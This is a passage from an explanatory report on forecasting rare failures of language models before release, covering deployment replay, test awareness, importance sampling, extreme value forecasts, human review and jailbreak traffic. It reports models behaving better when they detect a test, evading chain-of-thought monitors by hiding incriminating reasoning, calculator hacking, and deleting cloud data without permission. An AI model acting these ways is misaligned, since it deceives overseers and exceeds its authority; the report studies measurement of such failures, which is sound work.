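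Changes in users' prompts can matter more in other cases. Replay got only one large change wrong, the one for sexual content in GPT-5.2. Replaying GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's conversations gave 38 flags per 100,000, but the real rate was 89. When OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.2's own conversations, the rate was 100. This suggests that the replay environment was probably adequate and that users' prompts had probably changed.

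More recent conversations might reduce this error. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the replay ended on 31 January, 40 days before the measurement of GPT-5.4 began. In the earlier deployments, failure rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions rather than from what users sent.

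The later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, describes a check that a developer can make before release. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the resulting failure rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content, which is mostly consistent with chance, and 1.5 for dishonest and similar behaviour, where several errors were too large to be chance. To forecast changes, OpenAI then compared a replay of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the replay of GPT-5.5. This comparison removes the error caused by the replay environment only if that error affects both models by the same factor.

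That comparison predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful answers about mental health. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* also describes drawing conversations at random and replaying the last answer of each. If this description is literal, a conversation with two answers gets as much weight as one with a hundred, which could understate failures that occur mainly in long conversations.

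### Replaying work with tools

An accurate environment is hardest to build for models that act through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original record of the session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell each simulated session from the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer judge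 was wrong 42% of the time.

These results show that one judge model could not easily tell the sessions apart, but they do not show that the failure rates match. Some evidence on the rates comes from a replay of employees' coding sessions, in which seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, were more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's monitoring found increases of similar size when its employees began using GPT-5.6 Sol.

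### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users, making the measured failure rate too low. Real conversations should contain fewer clues than prompts written by researchers. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by having separate copies of the model judge whether each record was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for remarks about being tested for good behaviour and for any thinking about how it would be graded or monitored.

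| | Real traffic | Replay | Tests designed to provoke scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | nearly 100% |
| Remarks about being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Thinking about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

At least 98.9% of records from ordinary coding and mathematics tests were also judged to be tests, mainly because of formats such as exam questions. Replay therefore removes most of this problem for ordinary conversations.

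Oddly, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested less often in the replay than in real traffic. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happened less in replays without simulated tools. If so, a lower rate of suspicion can mean that the replay leaves out difficult situations real users run into, so it isn't always a sign of a better replay.

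### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting the collectors publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent traffic. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower failure rate in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time.

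*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65. WildChat prompts also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the behaviour did not exist when users wrote them. A frame of old prompts can therefore expose a new failure if the prompts still call for the behaviour that goes wrong.

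Forecasts from WildChat are much less accurate for failures connected with tools and long tasks. The average error for six such categories was about 37 times that of the others, although a few extreme misses probably account for most of the difference. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outside researchers also usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. In the main study, hiding it from the graders raised the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, the error rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, with the largest increase in the category for hiding uncertainty.

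Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. One possible explanation is that ordinary chats reflect how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious one, that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults such as invented facts. If so, the agreement is little evidence about rare, severe failures.

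### Kinds of failure that nobody has listed

A grader can only count failures that someone has described. The automatic audit is meant to find the others. The team also registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of 0.00286% or more, about 1 in 35,000 answers.

The threshold follows from the sample size. A kind of misbehaviour that occurs at the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 answers, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there are at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour, the chance that any of them reaches the threshold but appears fewer than ten times is at most ten times that, or 5%. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic, which is consistent with the prediction.

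The calculation assumes that the audit always detects a new behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for this is limited to one case, calculator hacking, which was the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in this period. The audit would have found it before GPT-5.1's release, but OpenAI ran this test in hindsight, on a fairly common behaviour. If the audit detected only half of all examples and needed ten to identify a new kind, the threshold would double. The threshold would not apply to a behaviour that the audit could not detect.

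The 700,000 answers also came from real use after release. A replay of 200,000 answers would have a threshold of about 1 in 10,000 under the same assumptions.

### What human reviewers would add

Language models produced all the labels behind both these forecasts and the rates measured in real traffic. If a grader misses half of all harassment, it will miss about half in both the replay and real traffic. The forecast will then look accurate even though both rates are about half the true rate. Williams and colleagues' comparison therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict its graders' results, which is easier than predicting the true failure rate.

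A second phase of human review, as in the worked example, would address this. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 imply about 2,400 flags in a replay of 200,000 answers. At five minutes each, experts could read them all in 200 hours and remove the false positives. OpenAI's experience shows that such a review is worthwhile. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the model's poor score for hate on Challenging Prompts to requests for translations of hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow. OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details from conversations made the graders wrongly flag some answers as fabricated.

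Failures that the graders miss would take far more work to measure. To show that missed harassment would at most double the forecast of 36.5 per 100,000, experts would have to read about 8,200 unflagged answers and find no harassment, by the rule of three. The same reviews could cover all 20 categories, but they would take nearly 700 hours. For extremism, forecast at 1.3 per 100,000, the same standard would require reviewing about 230,000 answers, more than the whole replay produced.

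To measure how many serious cases its monitor for coding agents catches, OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of only 21 real records that people had labelled as serious. The monitor recognised them as serious in 97.6% of runs. Zvi Mowshowitz also remarks on the small number of records in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the system card. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity would be only 87%. If reviewers had found these records because the monitor had flagged them, verification bias would make even that bound too high.

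Flags from a monitor that reads the chain of thought are also hard to compare when one model reveals less than the other. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 45% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. Experts could check by reading a random sample of each model's unflagged tasks and judging what the model did to the files, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning.

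Human review cannot correct errors in the replay itself. If the grader was accurate, experts who read every replayed answer for calculator hacking would have confirmed a rate close to 1.7 per 100,000, because GPT-5.4 rarely did it in the replay. Reviewers also cannot find failures in traffic that OpenAI excluded, or in prompts that users began sending only after the release. They cannot make up for a small first phase either. A forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to two or three answers in 200,000, so it would be very uncertain even with perfect labels.

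### Outside checks and rarer failures

No outside group appears to have replicated these forecasts, and none could do so fully without a developer's private traffic. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes related work at the bank Nubank, which tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. These tests exposed failed tool calls and a faulty software configuration. But the simulations are meant to support development decisions, not to reproduce live traffic exactly, so they do not test OpenAI's results.

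OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with that model's real rates because it had changed the replay software too much in the meantime. As of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* in July 2026, GPT-5.4 was still the only model for which OpenAI had published forecasts made without knowledge of the real rates and then checked them. A developer who wants a record of accuracy over several releases has to keep the old software running long enough to score each forecast.

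OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling for such cases, with more replays of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely.

Suppose a screen that takes little compute could pick out the riskiest 1% of conversations, and 90% of these failures occurred there. If half of a million replays came from that group, they would contain 4.5 failures on average, compared with 0.1 in a million random replays. The developer would need to screen 50 million conversations to find enough risky ones. If only half of the failures were in the risky group, the replays would almost certainly miss the rest, and the estimate would typically be about half the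 true rate. Williams and colleagues add that even this kind of sampling would fail if a new model had abilities that users of the old one never had reason to try.

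## Experiments that sample towards rare failures

Two-phase sampling can find failures only if the first phase contains some. If a model fails once in ten million answers, a first phase of 100,000 answers has a 99% chance of containing no failures. Experts who read every answer would then find nothing, and a better screen would not help, because a screen only sorts answers that the model has already given. OpenAI's proposal to replay risky conversations more often helps if the developer can tell which conversations are risky. Importance sampling is more general, because the evaluator can draw prompts or answers from any distribution in which failures are more common and then reweight the results to match the original distribution.

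### The reweighted estimate

Take a single prompt first. Let P(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and Q(a) the probability of the same answer under the new distribution. The evaluator draws n answers from Q and labels each one with y, which is 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The estimated chance of an unsafe answer is

(1/n) Σ y · P(a)/Q(a), summed over the n answers.

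If an unsafe answer is 1,000 times as likely under Q as under P, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as Cordy's, since the Q in the weight cancels the probability Q of drawing the answer. For prompts, the weight is D(x)/q(x), where q is the distribution the evaluator draws prompts from. If the evaluator changes the distributions of both prompts and answers, they multiply the two weights.

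The new distribution has to be able to produce every failure that the old one can. Otherwise the estimate is too low on average, as it is when some prompts cannot enter the sample. Nobody knows beforehand what all the failures look like, so in practice the new distribution has to be able to produce everything that the old one can.

When Q produces a failure very rarely, the estimate is right on average but far off in any single sample, as it is when a prompt has a tiny inclusion density. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million, so the true rate is 2 in a million. Q produces the first failure in half of its answers but the second only once in 100,000, so their weights are 0.000002 and 0.1. In 99% of samples of 1,000 answers, the second failure does not appear. The estimate is then about 1 in a million, half the true rate, and the usual 95% interval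 runs from 0.94 to 1.06 in a million. In nearly all the other samples, the second failure appears once and raises the estimate to about 101 in a million, 50 times the true rate.

The evaluator gets no warning in the 99% of samples that miss the second failure, because every failure in them has the same small weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. If μ is the true probability, r the share of draws from Q that are failures, and C a measure of how unevenly Q amplifies the different failures, the variance is

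(μ²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + C/r].

C is zero when Q makes every failure more likely by the same factor. In the example, r is one half, so the first term in the brackets is 1, while the second is about 25,000. Making failures more frequent therefore helps little if the extra failures are all of one type. C is hard to measure. In a toy example by Yang and colleagues, most samples missed the neglected failures, so the value of C calculated from them was far too low.

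Long answers make large weights more likely. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the weight is a product of ratios, one per token. If each token of a 200-token answer is 5% more likely under the original model than under the new distribution, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

### Rare inputs

Some failures are rare because few prompts cause them. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied such failures in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. The models always output the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. A model "failed" when that token was a particular target, chosen so that between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random prompts produced it.

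The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words, in which each token was independent of the others. This made the probability of every prompt easy to calculate. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution to find the true probabilities, then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would almost never produce the target.

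They tried two versions of importance sampling. One raised the probabilities of individual tokens that made the target more likely. The other changed prompts one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that made the target more likely. They also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, which doesn't require finding a prompt that produces the target. Both versions of importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and the random walk did best on the largest model.

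The scoring made the methods look better than they would be in use. The score is undefined for an estimate of zero, and many of the estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. A developer could not make this adjustment, because the true probabilities are what the developer is trying to estimate.

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using the same models and range of probabilities but a score that allows estimates of zero. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no prompt that worked and returned zero. The best earlier extrapolation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for these targets.

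The paper's own method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The model's activations have to pass a sequence of thresholds, each closer to producing the target, and the estimate is the product of the chances of passing each threshold after passing the one before. Thirty steps with a chance of one half each give a probability of about one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those of the extrapolation method, but their errors varied more from target to target. The method relies on an assumed distribution for the activations, and some of the extreme activations it finds may not correspond to any real prompt.

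The best method depended on how the score penalized errors. When it penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method did best because it tended to overestimate. For the rarest targets, even the "true" probabilities are uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48%. This is still small compared with the methods' errors. Parulekar and Liu reported that the spread of those errors across targets was between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, or factors of about 4 to over 1,000.

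Neither experiment shows how to do this with real traffic, because nobody has a formula for D(x). A developer can avoid needing one by drawing from a log with unequal but known probabilities, as Pinterest does, but the sample can then only contain prompts that someone has already sent.

### Rare outputs to a fixed prompt

The likelihoods are much easier to obtain when the prompt stays fixed and only the answer varies, because a developer can calculate the exact probability of any answer under its own model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often five open models give harmful answers to 313 queries. The queries asked directly for harmful help, without any trick to get around the models' training. A language model judged the answers.

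They began with brute force. The table shows the share of queries that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 answers at temperature one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The rise from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B matters most for someone who can ask the same question thousands of times, since the average failure rate can still be low. If each query in that 74% received one harmful answer in 10,000, the failure rate over all 313 queries would be 7 in 100,000.

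Errors by the judge could also explain part of the rise. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries even if the model never failed. The judge was probably more accurate than this on Olmo-3-7B, where it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of queries, but its accuracy may differ between models.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of each model that was more likely to comply. They tuned the alteration on a tenth of the queries to keep the importance weights stable. With 1,000 answers per query, the estimates generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute force for the same accuracy, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in two of the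 models, and its advantage was largest when these were rare.

The comparison left out queries for which brute force had found no harmful answers, so it hardly tests probabilities below 1 in 10,000, where importance sampling would be most useful. Even at that level the brute-force estimate is imprecise, since one harmful answer in 10,000 is consistent with any true probability from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion for one query to Phi-4, and the experiment cannot confirm them.

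Yang and colleagues also sampled from an altered copy of the model, but tested much rarer events. They used two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and over 300 exactly defined events whose probabilities they could establish independently. For events that depended on the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to alter the model. But with 128 answers per estimate from the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16, for events rarer than one in ten million. That may be precise enough to distinguish a daily failure from one that happens once a decade, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as safe as the old one.

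Another method avoids weights. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed the predictions of the model Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant in different proportions and measured how often each mixture complied with harmful requests. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share rose, and they extended this trend to the original model. They tested whether the method could identify prompts that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. It needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling and also beat importance sampling. This shows that the method can rank prompts by risk, but not that its estimated rates are accurate.

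Liu and colleagues keep the original model and change how many times it continues each unfinished answer. At set points during generation, they group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in a failure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look risky. They can replace those 10 with 500 copies that share the same 1% of the total weight, and keep 500 of the other 990, which share the remaining 99%. Each risky copy then has a weight of 0.00002 and each ordinary answer a weight of 0.00198. The estimate is unbiased however badly the sorting works, just as a bad screen does not bias a two-phase estimate. The evaluator can also reuse the same answers if the definition of a failure changes, whereas a model altered to produce more of one kind of failure may rarely produce another.

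All these methods estimate p(x) for one prompt at a time, and small changes in wording can alter p(x) enormously. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 309 queries 25 times, without trying to make the query more likely to draw a harmful answer. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one query about spreading xenophobia harmfully, and a 19% chance for the most effective rewrite of that query. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate over everything users might ask.

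### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues measure p(x) for a modest random sample of prompts and forecast how high it will be for the worst prompt in a much larger sample. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution.

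They convert each p(x) to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)), which rises as p(x) rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The assumption about the tail is that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = a·ψ + b,

where a and b are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test sample. The forecast for the worst of n prompts is the score that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

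For example, suppose 1 in 100 prompts has a p(x) above 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has a p(x) above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the assumption it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. So 1 in 10,000 prompts should have a p(x) above 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and 1 in 100,000 should have one above 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly show no failures.

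In the main test, a language model wrote requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, for two Claude models and their untuned base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have had an average error of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases.

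In this test, p(x) was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which saved computation, but a real harmful answer could take many forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per request and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest p(x) would exceed one half. Importance sampling could improve the p(x) values used in such forecasts. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the rewritten queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewrites at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were rewordings of ones they had already measured.

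In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested the method on real users' prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They defined p(x) as the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050.

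Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated only a third of the time. If the tail curves away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the larger sample contains a rare and dangerous type of prompt that the test sample lacks, the forecast is too low. For example, a type that makes up one prompt in 100 million will probably be absent from a test of a million prompts, but will occur about 100 times in ten billion. The ten highest test scores then carry no information about it. This can happen even when both samples come from the same distribution, so perfect coverage of the traffic would not prevent it.

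Checking the shape of the tail takes far more data than fitting a line to ten points. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used toxicity scores for the outputs of four open models to estimate a number that describes how heavy the tail is. Adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change this number by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts per condition, but by only 0.009 with 30,000. The smaller samples had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. The tails were close to the Gumbel pattern once Zhou had rescaled the scores to remove their upper limit of 1, which gives the pattern some support. But these were scores of single outputs, not values of p(x), so they do not test the forecasts directly.

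### Adding human review

| Method | What the evaluator has to know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase review | The chance of selecting each output | Failures too rare to appear in the first phase |
| Importance sampling | The probability of each output under both distributions | Failures that the new distribution seldom produces |
| Extreme value forecast | The shape of the tail | Dangerous types of prompt absent from the test sample |

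In these experiments, importance sampling and extreme value forecasts also relied on automatic labels, while two-phase review uses experts. Importance sampling makes real failures easier to find but does not reduce the effect of false positives, since the weights of safe outputs average about one. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of a model's ordinary safe answers, those false positives would still add about 100 times as much to the estimate as a true failure rate of one in a million. Angell and colleagues used the same judge for importance sampling and brute force, so agreement between the two does not rule out this error.

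A developer can combine the two approaches by using importance sampling for the first phase and human review for the second. Let v be an output's weight from the first phase, and π its chance of review, which may depend on v and on the screen's result. If the first phase has n′ outputs, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n′) Σ v · y/π, summed over the reviewed outputs.

The combined weight is v/π because averaging over the random choice of reviews cancels π and leaves the importance sampling estimate for the first phase, which is itself unbiased.

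For example, suppose a model fails once in 100,000 answers, and an altered copy makes every failure 1,000 times as likely. The developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from the traffic and has the altered copy answer them. About 100 of the answers are failures, each with v = 0.001. The original model would have produced 0.1 failures on average. A screen flags 200 answers, including 90 of the failures. Experts review all the flagged answers and a tenth of the other 9,800.

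| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 200 | 980 |
| Failures found, on average | 90 | 1 |
| Combined weight of each failure | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Contribution to the estimated rate | 9 in a million | 1 in a million |

The total estimated from 1,180 reviews is 10 in a million, which equals the true rate. Plain random review would need about 300,000 reviews without a failure to show that the rate was below 10 in a million.

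The example is favourable because the altered copy amplifies every failure equally. If it left one type of failure as rare as before, an example of that type would have a v of about 1. Finding one among the unflagged answers would add 10/10,000 to the estimate, which is 100 times the true rate. An expert who wrongly called an ordinary safe answer unsafe would have the same effect, so a second expert's check is even more important here.

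The best probability of reviewing an output is proportional to its weight v multiplied by the square root of the probability that it is a failure. An output with a weight of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of being a failure should have the same chance of review as an output with a weight of 0.001 that is almost certainly a failure. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing many severe failures can itself be dangerous, even during a test, particularly if the model can act through tools.

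## Whether a sample can represent adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt is one that someone chooses because it is likely to make a particular model fail. The methods described so far all assume a fixed distribution of prompts, but attackers change their prompts in response to the model's answers. It is therefore unclear whether a developer can use any random sample, however large, to estimate how often the model will fail for attackers.

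### The case against and the case for

Attackers choose their prompts after seeing the model, so a frame that a developer builds before a release can contain only attacks on earlier models. If the developer has trained the new model to resist those attacks, replaying them will give a low failure rate that lasts only until attackers find new attacks that work.

Some attacks do not yet exist when the developer builds the frame. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) described this problem by comparing security with reliability engineering, in which a program receives inputs according to a stable "operational profile", a probability distribution over everything it might encounter. Engineers can in principle identify all those inputs beforehand, but an attacker sometimes invents an input that nobody has thought of. An attack can also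 go from practically impossible to common, and attackers drop it once it stops working. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that security never has a fixed operational profile, though they are unsure how much this matters, since nature also produces inputs that engineers failed to anticipate. In terms of Cordy's theorem, a new attack has an inclusion density of zero at the time of sampling, so no weight can correct for its absence from the sample.

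A further objection is that nobody knows how attackers choose their prompts, so an evaluator cannot weight an attack by the chance that somebody would think of it.

However, attackers are also users, so a random sample of live traffic contains their prompts at the actual frequency, and the evaluator doesn't have to recognise them. The failure rate over last month's traffic, attacks included, is well defined, and a random sample estimates it without bias. Williams and colleagues argue that when evaluators sample real conversations, coverage is largely a matter of drawing enough of them and having an audit sensitive enough to find the failures. They still consider stress tests crucial for the rarest risks.

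An evaluator can estimate the failure rate from sampled traffic without knowing how attackers choose their prompts. Those choices determine the population. The evaluator then draws a random sample from it, and design-based inference requires known probabilities only for this draw. Similarly, a survey can estimate household spending without a theory of why people buy what they buy.

The objection does apply to collections of attacks that testers have written or copied from the internet, because there the unknown process selects the sample itself. The share of these attacks that succeed is usually called the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that testers should first state what this rate is supposed to estimate. They propose a threat model that consists of a definition of success, a probability distribution over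 the attackers' goals, and the conditions under which the attackers work, such as their resources and knowledge of the model. Without these, a collection can include many prompts that don't test for the intended failure. One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes ten about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

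The disagreement is about how much attackers change their prompts between when the evaluator draws the sample and when somebody relies on the estimate. Such changes don't matter for a statement about last month's traffic, but a forecast of next month with the same model has to account for a month of them. Before a release, none of the attackers in the log has tried the new model, so they have yet to adapt to it. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts predicted large changes less well than ordinary traffic did, which suggests that prompts chosen for their effect on old models are poor predictors of how new ones behave.

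Even as a record of last month's prompts, a log can miss attackers more often than other users. Someone who wants help with a crime has more reason than most people to use temporary chats or withhold their data from model training, and OpenAI's replay study excluded both kinds of chats.

### How much the adversarial share can matter

Let ε be the share of traffic that is adversarial, θ_P the failure rate on ordinary prompts and θ_Q the failure rate on adversarial ones. The overall failure rate is

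θ = (1 − ε)θ_P + εθ_Q.

Suppose a developer has measured θ_P as 0.2% and knows that 1% of prompts are adversarial, but knows nothing about θ_Q. Then θ could be anywhere from about 0.2% (0.99 × 0.2%), if no attack works, to about 1.2%, if every attack works. The width of this range always equals the adversarial share ε, however many ordinary prompts the experts review. In the worked example, the usual 95% interval is about 0.18 percentage points wide. An adversarial share of only 0.18%, or about 1 in 550 prompts, would create a range of the same width.

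A sample of live traffic narrows the range of possible values of θ for the period it covers. Among 100,000 sampled outputs, about 1,000 would be answers to adversarial prompts, and the reviews would reflect how often these attacks worked. If 5% of the attacks succeeded, θ was 0.25%. In the future, it could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2% if attackers changed their prompts but sent no more of them.

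That assumption about ε may be too optimistic, because a successful attack attracts imitators. If publishing an attack doubles adversarial traffic to 2%, and half of the adversarial prompts succeed, the failure rate rises to about 1.2%, the same as in the earlier worst case.

Estimating ε is also difficult because reviewers can see a prompt but not the intention behind it. For example, a nurse and a poisoner may ask about the same overdose. The developer needs to separate prompts by intention only to work out what might happen if attackers change their behaviour, not to estimate last month's overall rate θ.

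### How fast attacks change

Little direct evidence exists on how soon the attacks in real traffic change after a release. In a related study, *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

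Retraining the detector every week, with its own verdicts as labels, reduced the share of attacks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged in both cases. Since this worked without anyone labeling prompts after the first month, each week's attacks must have resembled those of the weeks before. A developer who drew a new sample every week would have covered most of the attacks.

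However, this collection probably makes attacks look more stable than they are. Piet and colleagues took the attacks from public sources, including a website where people shared them, which they sampled in proportion to users' votes. They left out attacks spread over several turns and attacks tailored to a single request, and assumed that attackers did not try to get around the detector. The data would not include attacks that people kept private or designed to defeat a particular defence. The prompts are also three years old.

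More recently, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its testers had found attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request in every system they had tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025). *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes attackers and defenders as evolving together. This makes a θ_Q near zero implausible for a developer who faces skilled attackers. But the institute measured whether experts can break a system, not how often users do, and few users may have the skill or patience. Its results therefore don't indicate where between 0.2% and 1.2% the failure rate in traffic would lie.

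### Repeated attempts

A failure rate counts every answer, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the model fail, the chance of at least one failure is 1% after 100 attempts, 50% after about 6,900, and 63% after 10,000. The same calculation applies to a whole service. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

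Two models with the same average failure rate can differ greatly in how well they withstand repeated attempts at the same request. Suppose model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it receives a harmful request, whatever the request is, while model B always fails on 1 harmful request in 10,000 and never fails on the others.

| Attempts at each request | Requests that succeed at least once, model A | Model B |
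|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% |

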